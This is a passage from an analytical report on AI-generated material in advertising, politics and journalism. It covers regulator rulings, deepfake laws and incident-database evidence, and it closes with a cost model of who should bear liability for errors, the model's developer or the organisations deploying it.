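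Zomato, an Indian rival, had faced this version of the problem two years earlier. In August 2024 it announced that it would remove AI-generated food photos from its app. *Misleading menu* (The Star, 2025) quotes Zomato as saying that customers saw the pictures as a breach of trust and that the pictures led to more complaints and refunds. Just Eat paused its tool to fix it, whereas Zomato gave up on such pictures altogether. Zomato's decision makes more sense if the problem is that the picture doesn't show the customer's actual dinner, because a better image generator won't change that.

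### A Christmas advert that people disliked

McDonald's Netherlands released a 45-second AI-generated advert on 6 December 2025. It called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year" and showed Santa in a traffic jam and a Dutch cyclist, loaded with presents, slipping in the snow. Its message was that people should shelter in a McDonald's until January. Many viewers hated it. The New Daily's *McDonald’s drops ‘creepy’ AI Christmas ad after viewer backlash* (2025) reports that the company removed the video three days later and called the episode "an important learning".

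McDonald's advert had not misled anyone about its food. The company's statement, in BNN Bloomberg's *Not lovin' it* (2025), did not apologise for using AI. It said McDonald's had wanted to show how stressful the holidays can be, but had learned from comments and press coverage that many of its guests consider them the most wonderful time of the year. This explanation was convenient, because many of the complaints were about AI, but it may be partly true. One widely shared post objected that the advert was fully AI-generated, looked repulsive, and was more cynical about Christmas than the Grinch. An advert made by a film crew could have had the last two faults.

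The Sweetshop, the production company that made the advert with the agency TBWA\Neboko, defended the method. Its chief executive, Melanie Bridge, wrote that ten people had worked on the advert full-time for five weeks, and that this took far more hours than a traditional shoot. Emlyn Davies, of another production company, replied that ten people was a tiny number compared with live action, and asked about the actors and choir who would have been in a live-action version. Davies was worried about who gets paid, while Bridge was answering the charge that AI work is lazy.

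McDonald's does not seem to have owed anybody here more than a better advert. Some viewers felt that a rich company should spend its money on hiring people, which is a reasonable opinion, but they had no claim to a refund or a correction. The company withdrew the video because its customers disliked it, and public dislike is the normal check on advertising that is ugly but honest.

### How regulators apply old rules to AI advertising

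Britain's advertising codes contain no rules specific to AI, and the ASA applies the same code however an ad was made. In the robot puppy case, it considered that the scenes showed "real and/or AI-generated puppies" and did not need to find out which. It asked what buyers would expect from the pictures and voice-over, and whether the seller, WiggyDog, could show that the toy met those expectations. On 25 March 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026), the ASA ruled the ad misleading because WiggyDog could not.

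This approach avoids a difficult technical question. If the rule had applied only to AI images, the regulator would have had to prove that the puppies were artificial, and WiggyDog could have avoided the rule by filming a real puppy. But the penalty is weak. The ASA told the seller not to run the ad again or exaggerate in future, and it cannot fine anyone. It also ruled against ads saying that a craftsman called "Henry" had made boots by hand, a claim for which it had seen no evidence. Osborne Clarke lists the other party in that case as "Person(s) Unknown", so the ruling may have had little effect on the advertiser.

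The ASA has held brands responsible for ads made by automated systems. The clothing brand Stripe & Stare used Google's automated tools to produce an ad, which the ASA found presented a model as a sexual object. ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* explains that the brand was still primarily responsible. In an earlier case, which did not necessarily involve generative AI, a third-party site automatically turned an e-cigarette seller's eBay listing into an ad. The seller, Golden Vape, said it had never advertised on Google, but RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* reports that the regulator held it responsible.

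That goes further than the European Commission's reading of "deployer", which requires an organisation to have made some decision about the use of AI. It seems harsh on a small seller that did not know the ad existed, but the seller profits from the sale and can take its listing down. If Golden Vape could pass the blame to an aggregator, any advertiser could avoid blame by arranging to have one.

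In 2026, the ASA upheld a complaint about an ad implying that viewers could use an AI app to remove a woman's clothing from a picture. The app didn't allow users to make nude images, but according to Lewis Silkin's *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool* (2026), the ASA found that the ad still condoned altering and exposing women's bodies without their consent. The company withdrew its ads and promised stricter internal review. Unlike most of the products in this section's advertising cases, which were worse than advertised, this app was less harmful than its ad implied.

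Labels play a small part in the British system. ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* says there is no blanket legal duty to disclose AI in British ads. It recommends that advertisers ask whether people would be misled without a label and, if so, whether a label would clarify the message or contradict it. A label on an AI-generated influencer might prevent confusion. But if a cosmetics company shows skin that its cream can't produce, adding "made with AI" leaves the customer with the same false idea of the cream. Similarly, labelling every picture on House of Illuminati's website would not have shown customers how empty the warehouse was.

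### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York instead requires businesses to label AI-generated actors in commercial advertisements, whether or not the ad misleads anyone about the product. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. It was the first such state law, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* notes, and a similar bill was pending in California at the time. The EU's AI Act also requires labels on deepfakes.

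The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset made with generative AI or a software algorithm and meant to give the impression of a human performer, but not recognisable as any identifiable one. A business that makes an ad and has actual knowledge that it contains such a performer must "conspicuously disclose" this. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and billboard owners that only carry the ad are not liable.

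Several kinds of advertising fall outside the law:

- ads for films, television programmes, games and similar works, provided that the work uses the synthetic performer in a consistent way
- audio ads
- ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words

The definition also leaves out copies of recognisable performers, whose rights come from other laws. The state's Fashion Workers Act, for example, restricts the use of models' digital replicas without their express consent, according to 4As' *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*. The new law therefore mainly covers invented people, and it benefits viewers and, less directly, the actors who might otherwise have got the job.

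Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, names the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as the law's biggest supporter. The 4As, a trade body for advertising agencies, objected that the law would create uncertainty and burden brands that advertise in New York. The state's broadcasters welcomed the law's exemptions but thought its definition of a synthetic performer was too broad.

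The agencies are right that there is uncertainty. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* notes that nobody yet knows how the state will count violations. If one ad shown ten thousand times is one violation, a large brand can treat the $1,000 penalty as a minor production cost. If each showing counts, the same ad could cost nearly $50 million. Members of the public can't sue under the law, so the answer depends on how the state enforces it.

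The "actual knowledge" test may also give less scrupulous brands a reason not to ask their agencies about AI use. A brand that wanted to behave well would put the question in the agency's contract, much as Australian departments now do with consultants.

The New York law would have done little about the cases above. The Glasgow pictures mostly showed sweets, and Just Eat's showed food rather than people. McDonald's would probably have had to label its artificial cast if it had run the advert in New York after June 2026, but the viewers who complained about AI had already noticed it. The law does cover invented people who recommend products that work well, which ordinary rules on misleading ads mostly miss.

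### The Biden robocall

Advertising regulators can check whether a product matches its picture, but political campaigns have no product to check. American law also protects political speech far more strongly than it protects advertising. The authorities went furthest in a case involving a telephone call.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

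Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the call, and Kramer said he had acted alone. Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the audio. He said it took less than twenty minutes with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and that he did not know how Kramer would distribute it.

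| Party | Part in the call | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Commissioned the audio and arranged the calls | $6 million federal fine; acquitted of all criminal charges |
| Paul Carpenter | Made the audio | No charges |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice-cloning software | No penalty; it suspended the account responsible |
| Life Corporation | Sent out the calls | Order from New Hampshire to stop |
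| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls onto the telephone network | $1 million settlement |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, imposed the fine. In February 2024 it had announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. But it fined Kramer in September 2024 under a different law, which forbids faking a caller ID to defraud or harm people. Using Sullivan's number for the same calls would have broken that law even if a human impressionist had read the script.

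The FCC penalised Lingo for a similarly conventional offence. American carriers rate each call to show how sure they are of its origin. The highest rating means that the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer is entitled to use the number. Lingo gave these calls that rating without verifying this. A telephone company can't be expected to listen to calls and recognise a cloned voice, but it can check whose number a customer is using. ElevenLabs was in a better position to notice that someone was cloning Biden's voice, but the FCC's rules apply to callers and carriers, not to companies that make audio software.

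New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all of them. Kramer had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI before somebody used it to do real damage. His lawyers argued that the primary was little more than a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that Biden was not a candidate, since he had not registered to run and his name was not on the ballot, and pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name.

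Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so it isn't clear which argument worked. The acquittal is better evidence that these offences were hard to prove than that the call was harmless. The prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the FCC could impose its fine through its own civil procedure. Kramer told the Associated Press after the verdict that he would not pay the fine. If he doesn't, the telephone company's payment will be the only large sum the government collects over the call.

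### Schumer, Mamdani and an arrested protester

In October 2025, during a long shutdown of the US government, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It showed him grinning and repeating the words "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this about the shutdown in an interview that Punchbowl News published as text. He was describing his party's political position in the dispute, but the video made him appear to enjoy other people's hardship.

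The committee had put a small AI label in a corner of the video. When people objected, its communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, replied that AI was not going away and that campaigns could "adapt & win or pine & lose". Her reply didn't address whether the video was misleading. The accuracy of the quotation was a better defence, but the committee had made up the speaker's face and tone, and people judge a remark by those as well as by its words.

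A few days later Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-generated video called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", about his opponent. It showed Mamdani eating rice with his hands and a series of invented criminals endorsing him, including a Black shoplifter in a keffiyeh. The campaign deleted it quickly, after critics called it racist. A spokesperson said a junior staff member had accidentally posted an unfinished draft that nobody had approved.

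Posting the video was probably a missed check, like those in newsrooms and government departments, but that doesn't explain why someone working for the campaign had produced the draft. The video's main fault wasn't factual either, since few viewers can have believed that the criminals were real. An approval process helps in such a case only if the person who gives final approval objects to the content.

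In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, had already posted a version in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. The White House's version showed her sobbing and was not labelled as altered. Journalists overlaid the two and found that they matched apart from the changes. The White House did not claim that its post was an accident. When asked about it, officials pointed to a post by Kaelan Dorr, a communications official, which included the line "The memes will continue."

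The picture looked like an ordinary arrest photograph, and the text above it announced an actual arrest. Most people would have had no reason to doubt it if Noem had not already posted the original, so calling it a meme wrongly suggests that viewers were in on the joke. The case is also more serious than the Schumer video in some other ways, because Levy Armstrong was a private citizen facing criminal charges, the publisher was the government prosecuting her, and potential jurors could see the picture. She would also have had trouble suing over it, because the main statute allowing damages claims against the federal government excludes libel and slander.

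### The 2026 midterms

Candidates for the November 2026 midterm elections had started using these methods a year ahead. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for Jon Ossoff's Senate seat in Georgia, published a video in which an AI version of Ossoff said that he had voted to keep the government shut and had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff had never said this. Collins's campaign defended the video as a new way of reaching voters directly. The committee behind the Schumer video could at least point to a quotation, but the insult to farmers in Collins's video was invented, and Georgia has many farmers.

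In March 2026 the Senate Republicans' committee again used real words, publishing a video of more than a minute in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out some of his old social media posts. The video also showed him praising the posts in comments that the real Talarico had not made. A small, faint label identified the video as AI-generated. The committee responded to critics by saying that Democrats were upset about hearing what their candidate had written.

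The committee could have shown the posts on screen or had an actor read them aloud, and voters would have learned the same facts about Talarico. The imitation added the impression that he still stood by the posts and was pleased with them. A viewer who missed the label could not tell the quotations from the additions.

Some political fakes make their point without being believed. In the Texas Republican primary, Ken Paxton's campaign used AI to show his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, to suggest that Cornyn was too friendly with Democrats. A newspaper cartoonist could have drawn the same scene. A law against political deepfakes has to allow this kind of fake while prohibiting the invented Ossoff, and legislators have found that difficult.

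### State laws and the rulings against California's

By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had laws on AI in election campaigns. Most require a label, forbid deceptive material close to an election, or do both. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. Minnesota's law also carries criminal penalties, and the social media company X sued to overturn it in April 2025.

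Such laws cover less than their titles suggest. The Talarico video came out about eight months before the general election, far outside the period the Texas law covers. Schumer's seat was not up for election until 2028, so a law that protects only current candidates would not have helped him. Levy Armstrong was not a candidate. The Texas law is also limited to video, so it would not apply to audio like the Biden robocall.

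California passed two of the broadest laws in September 2024, partly in response to a video by Christopher Kohls, an online political satirist. Kohls had imitated Kamala Harris's voice in a fake campaign advert in which she called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it with millions of people without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal and promised to sign a bill. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed it, and the video platform Rumble, the satirical website the Babylon Bee and X also brought challenges.

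One of the laws, AB 2839, banned distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates, in most cases for 120 days before an election, and allowed anyone who received it to sue. Satire was legal only with a label in text as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls argued that such a label would leave no room for the picture in his video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

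The other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label such material. Mendez struck it down the same month because Section 230, a federal statute, prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He therefore didn't have to decide whether the law also violated free speech. A third California law, which requires political committees to say when they have used AI in their advertisements, was not part of these cases.

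Opponents of such laws rely heavily on the Supreme Court's view that lies do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are lies. In 2012 the court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, and several justices thought the usual remedy for a false statement was a true one. Politicians can answer a fake more easily than most people, since reporters will print their denials, and they can also sue for defamation. Opponents also worry that people in power will write the rules with their own critics in mind, as Newsom's reaction to Kohls illustrates. A judge or an official would have to decide what is "materially deceptive" in the middle of a campaign, and cautious satirists might give up before getting a ruling.

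Supporters reply that a realistic fake is different from an ordinary lie. If Collins says that Ossoff despises farmers, voters can discount it because they know he is an opponent, but a convincing fake of Ossoff saying it seems to be evidence from Ossoff himself. A denial may also come too late. New Hampshire's voters got the robocall on Sunday and voted on Tuesday, while a defamation suit usually takes years. Consent is also a problem because candidates accept criticism when they enter public life but have not agreed to act in an opponent's advert.

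Both arguments are fairly strong, but they apply to different material. The case for a ban is strongest when the message is about voting itself. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, and a call telling people to save their vote fits that description well. The case is weakest for parody like Kohls's, which exaggerates on purpose. Material that puts invented words in an opponent's mouth falls in between, and requiring the campaign to label its own work would be much easier to defend there than a general ban on distribution.

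Labels are a modest remedy, though. The Senate Republicans labelled both their videos, so a basic labelling law might not have changed either, and experiments have produced mixed results on how much labels affect what viewers believe. Legislators can require larger lettering, but the California ruling suggests that a label can be so large that it suppresses the speech. Anyone who shares a clip can also crop out a label of any size, or omit the word "parody" as Musk did.

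## How common are these failures, and what does the public record leave out?

The failures described so far are those somebody noticed, proved and wrote about. Nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed, or how often organisations used AI for the same work without trouble. To learn more, some researchers count the cases in incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI failures. Others check a sample of published articles, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

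### Where the databases get their cases

The AI Incident Database is modelled on accident reporting in aviation, where US law requires airlines to report accidents. No such general duty existed for AI, so the database relies on cases that reached the press. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as representative only of "public incidents". A research assistant collected most of the first cases by starting from an existing set of links and reading the top three pages of Google results.

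A small number of contributors sent in the database's later entries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what those people happen to read.

AIAAIC, a second collection, also has people review each case. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a third, which uses software to sort news stories. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may count as a new incident.

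### The Carnegie Mellon study

The most useful count for generative AI comes from a Carnegie Mellon University paper, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and manually selected the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's collection because software curates it and it defines incidents more broadly.

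Two of the authors practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that seemed to have contributed. When they couldn't tell whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. In one case a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though that had been the wrong decision. This is a sensible way to study risk, but it means the dataset includes unconfirmed harms.

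The paper linked 301 incidents to the way someone used the AI, 118 to its development and evaluation, 112 to its design (mostly how developers collected training data) and 9 to its release. These counts add up to 540, more than the number of incidents, because some incidents had more than one kind of failure.

About 60% of the incidents involved a problem with use, but the more detailed codes don't support the conclusion that most of the harm comes from organisations that publish AI output carelessly.

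| Code | Times used | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Using AI to harm others, for example by fraud or fake pornography |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Using AI where people expected human skill, work or creativity |
| Hallucination | 56 | False output (counted under development) |
| Improper use | 23 | Using AI for professional work without properly reviewing the output |
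| Contested use | 7 | Disputes over whether anyone used AI at all |

Malicious use accounts for about two thirds of the use-related incidents, and many of those were deepfake scams and impersonations. Improper use, the code closest to Deloitte's mistake in Australia, covers fewer than 5% of the incidents. Adding undisclosed or unwelcome use brings the total to at most 103 incidents, about a fifth of the dataset. Even that total includes cases unlike Deloitte's, such as students cheating and the controversy over an AI-generated picture that won a state fair art competition.

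Leaving out malicious use wouldn't isolate the institutions' mistakes either, because the code also covers political fakes. Li and colleagues cite, for example, an AI image that Donald Trump posted of Kamala Harris speaking at a convention with communist flags. The code can therefore include both campaign videos and criminals' phone calls.

A collection's selection criteria can change these proportions. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, left scams and intentional misuse out of its list of notable AI failures from 2025. The list consists largely of embarrassing errors by technology companies, media outlets and public figures, including the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list and the McDonald's advert.

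Hallucination and improper use often occur together. When a lawyer's filing cites a case that a chatbot invented, the incident gets both codes and counts towards both the development and use totals. Li and colleagues reason that the harm needed both failures. That is right, but it means the totals can't show how to divide the blame between the lawyer and the developer. In their preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues "caused" most of the incidents. In the published version, they say only that the incidents are "associated with" such failures, because press reports rarely contain enough detail to establish a cause.

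### Developers and deployers in the data

The study also can't show how often deployers, as opposed to developers, were at fault. Its "developer/deployer" category covers both companies that build models and those that customise them, while organisations that only use a system are classed as "end user (organization)". New York City, which had its own chatbot built, would presumably belong with OpenAI in the first category, while Deloitte's use of ChatGPT to tidy citations would put it in the second. Under the EU's definition, both the city and Deloitte are deployers. More importantly, these categories record who suffered harm, not who was responsible for it.

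The AI Incident Database has separate fields for developer and deployer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 of its incidents, covering all kinds of AI, and found that the same organisation filled both fields in almost 45% of them. Large technology companies were involved in 68% of that group, often because of a Tesla crash or an incident on a social network. A "deployer" in the database is therefore often a company running its own product, which is very different from a newspaper using someone else's.

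The deployer field can also include people whom few would call deployers. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found an incident in which the database listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. The researchers pooled 9,001 incidents from all three databases and had a language model re-identify providers and deployers under the AI Act's definitions, checking a sample against a human coder. The resulting data would be a better starting point for counting deployers' failures, although the researchers used it to study what companies tell investors.

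### Checking articles that nobody had complained about

The audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* tested published articles instead of relying on the databases. Its researchers ran 186,507 articles, published online by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed the use of AI, and the researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers.

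These figures depend on the detector. Its maker reports that it wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, and an independent study put the rate at 0.08%. The audit's researchers, some of whom work for the maker, also tested the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. Even at that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 articles in the whole sample, and it flagged about 17,000.

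False alarms therefore probably explain very little of the result, but the 9.1% figure is still inexact. GPTZero, another detector, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had called human but on only 392 of 500 that it had called AI-generated, perhaps because GPTZero misses more AI text. A detector that checks only the finished article also can't show how the writer did the research. If, as Benj Edwards said, a human wrote the text of the Ars Technica article with the false quotations, even a perfect detector would have passed it.

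AI use also doesn't imply error, since an AI-written weather report may be entirely correct. The researchers checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written.

If those proportions held across the whole sample, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and about 8,500 human-written ones would have contained such a claim in a single summer. The human-written total is higher because there were many more human-written articles. By comparison, the AI Incident Database had recorded 1,460 incidents of all kinds worldwide when Mengesha and colleagues looked in 2026. Both estimates are very rough, as each rests on 100 articles. But they suggest that the known newspaper cases are a tiny fraction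 of the total, and that AI was far from the only source of falsehoods.

In Press Gazette's *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) checked 250 articles quoting experts, 50 from each of five British newspaper titles. They counted 24 experts who did not exist, could not be traced or were unnamed. One was a travel writer whose supposed employer admitted she was not a real person.

That is nearly 10%, but the figure can't be applied to the British press as a whole. The reporters chose *The Sun*, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Star* because earlier research had found them publishing fake experts. The figure also doesn't measure AI use, since a public relations firm can invent an expert without AI. The sample does show that readers of these titles had a fair chance of encountering a dubious expert in stories of this type, which a list of exposed fakes could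 not have shown.

### Which failures become public

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a case must pass through to enter a database. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach someone willing to report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and accepted as an incident.

Errors at well-known organisations are more likely to be noticed. Thousands of people read the *New York Times* closely, and some of them write in when a quotation looks wrong. In the newspaper audit, however, Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, against 9.3% at smaller ones. A minority of the small papers accounted for much of the difference, as the typical one had about 3% of its articles flagged. Still, the heaviest users of AI seem to be among the papers that the fewest outsiders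 read, so the famous cases are probably a poor guide to where most of the errors are.

Some errors are also much easier to prove than others. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a book doesn't exist, and a journalist can safely publish that finding. If a consultant's chatbot misread the evidence and recommended the wrong policy, but every footnote was correct, an expert might disagree with the report but could hardly prove that software was to blame. The false references in Deloitte's Australian report came to light because people could check them, but they weren't necessarily its worst faults.

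Publishers can remove the evidence too. *The Sun* deleted five of the articles that Press Gazette had asked about. According to Indicator, Fox News updated a story based on an AI-generated video without apologising and seems to have deleted it later. If an outlet changes or deletes a story before anyone saves a copy, the failure never enters the record. Li and colleagues add that people may hide unsanctioned AI use at work, which would make it rare in the databases even if it is common.

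Companies rarely disclose these incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. Companies that had only deployed the system had warned investors about that type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided it. Because the filings are meant for investors, a company may leave out an incident that is too small to affect its finances, even if it seriously harmed someone.

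The public record leaves out almost all successful uses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, notes that people seldom report the controls that worked. If an editor finds an invented quotation in a draft and deletes it, no news story or incident report follows. So the databases include failures of human review but hardly any of its successes.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

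The OECD's monthly count of AI incidents and hazards has been rising. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such a count depends on how readily people report failures, how much they use AI, and how often that use goes wrong.

They illustrate this with conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that harmful responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third. These are rough figures, based on applying OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots, and their own model put only a 59% probability on use having grown while harm per use fell. The number of failures at newspapers could easily rise while the rate fell as well, if AI use grew faster than editors got better at checking it.

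A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If journalists lose interest in failures such as invented quotations, which were news in 2023, the databases could record fewer failures even if failures are no less common.

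Repeated samples are better evidence of a trend. The newspaper audit applied the same detector to opinion pieces from three national papers over several years, and the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. That is good evidence that AI use increased there, but the researchers did not check the facts in those pieces year by year, so the audit doesn't show whether errors also increased.

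### What the cases can still establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The *Sun-Times* reading list proves that invented books can get past several organisations and into print. A case can also disprove a general claim, as Deloitte's Australian report disproved the idea that training staff is enough.

But we can't tell from the Deloitte case whether training usually helps. We would need to know about the trained teams that caught their errors, and newspapers have no reason to report on them. For the same reason, we can't use a collection of public failures to work out what proportion of AI-assisted reports contain false sources, or whether government departments are more careless than newsrooms.

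Even the account of how a failure happened is often incomplete. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who edit the database, regard some uncertainty about causes and severity as unavoidable. The organisations involved rarely help to reduce it. Of the 163 reports that the database had tagged as responses to incidents, Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. Those five promised improvement without explaining what the organisation had learned.

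The missing figures are mostly in the deployers' own files. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with deployers to obtain their audit data and their logs of errors caught before they did harm. A newspaper could record how many AI-assisted drafts its editors checked and how many invented quotations they found. CNET's audit of its AI-written explainers produced figures of this kind, but only after somebody complained.

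## What should the model's developer answer for?

In most of the cases so far, the organisation that published the output took the blame, and the company that built the model paid nothing. That is fair if the publisher could have caught the error and the developer couldn't have prevented it. Neither condition always holds, and whether they do depends a good deal on the product.

### The agent of whoever deploys it

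Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that the law should hold deployers responsible by treating an AI system as their agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. A company is liable for errors in summaries written by people it hires, and it must honour a contract that a human agent signs in its name. They argue that both duties should stay the same when software does the job. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI that is cheaper and also spares them the blame for mistakes.

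That point about incentives is the best part of the argument, and it applies no matter who built the software. Schneier and Sanders are content that some services, such as AI lawyers and doctors, may not be profitable under such a rule.

Their main example is less helpful. They were writing about a German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above its search results. Google builds the model and also puts the answers before the public, so holding the deployer responsible and holding the developer responsible come to the same thing. (Their figure of 16,000 wrong overviews a second is also too high, because it assumes that every Google search produces one.)

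The comparison with human staff works less well when the developer and deployer are different companies. People don't blame a university when a writer it taught makes a mistake, but a writer works for only a few employers at once. A fault in a popular model, such as a tendency to invent references, affects all its deployers together, and most of them can only work around it.

### What developers know and control

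The developer has test results on far more questions than any one customer will ask, and it advertises the product for particular uses. It can also make its model decline to answer more often, which seemed to help in the citation test by Topaz and colleagues, but customers don't want a model that refuses many of their requests.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that American courts should hold the makers of chatbots accountable for the harm they cause. A New York University law clinic proposed a narrower test in a defamation case against OpenAI. It urged the judge to reject both sides' "all-or-nothing" positions and ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the error with a different design (Law360, *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, 2025). Under that test, a developer would be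 liable if it had ignored an easy fix, but not if it had done what it reasonably could. The test's weakness is that the developer holds most of the evidence about possible fixes.

Developers can fairly reply that they don't know what a customer will do with the output. This reply is weaker for uses the developer has advertised. A company that sells its model for legal research should expect people to ask the model for cases.

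### One fix or a thousand checks

An invented example shows why it matters who pays. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same model and each loses $5,000 a month to its errors. Each could spend $3,000 a month on having staff review the output, which would remove 80% of its loss. The developer could instead spend a total of $200,000 a month improving the model, which would halve the errors for every organisation.

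| What they do | Remaining losses | Cost of review and fix | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5.0m | $0 | $5.0m |
| Review only | $1.0m | $3.0m | $4.0m |
| Fix only | $2.5m | $0.2m | $2.7m |
| Both | $0.5m | $3.2m | $3.7m |

If the deployers bear all the losses, each will spend $3,000 on review to save $4,000. The developer loses nothing from the errors, so it has no reason to fix them. Everyone is behaving sensibly, but together they spend $1.3m a month more than they would with the fix alone. If the developer bears all the losses, it will spend $200,000 to save $2.5m, the deployers won't review, and the total will be the lowest in the table.

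That looks like a strong argument for making developers pay, but it depends heavily on the price of review. If review cost $1,000 instead of $3,000, the total would be $2.0m with review alone and $1.7m with both measures. It would still be $2.7m if the developer bore all the losses, because deployers would have no reason to do reviews that were well worth the price.

Checking references takes little work, but checking a chatbot's live answers one by one would take so much that the deployer might as well have its staff answer the questions. So the example is a stronger argument for holding deployers responsible for reports and articles than for chatbots.

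Making the developer bear a small share of the losses gives it no reason to fix the model in this example. If review costs $3,000, as before, and the developer has to reimburse 20% of all losses, each deployer still bears 80% of its own. Review then saves each deployer $3,200, so it remains worthwhile. The developer pays 20% of the $1.0m in losses that gets past review, or $200,000. If it fixed the model, review would cost deployers more than it saved them, and they would stop reviewing. Losses would rise to $2.5m, and the developer would owe $500,000 on top of the cost of the fix.

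At 30%, however, review would save each deployer only $2,800, so the deployers stop reviewing, and the developer faces a bill of $1.5m without the fix or $950,000 with it. The turning point is 25%. That figure applies only to this example, but real deployers who check carefully also reduce what errors cost the developer, which weakens the developer's reason to prevent them.

### Do contracts and insurance pass the cost back?

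Making only deployers liable could still lead the developer to fix the model if deployers pressed it to. In the example, each deployer would be $1,500 a month better off with a fixed model and no review, so it should be willing to pay the developer an extra $200. The developer could also lose customers to a rival with a more accurate model.

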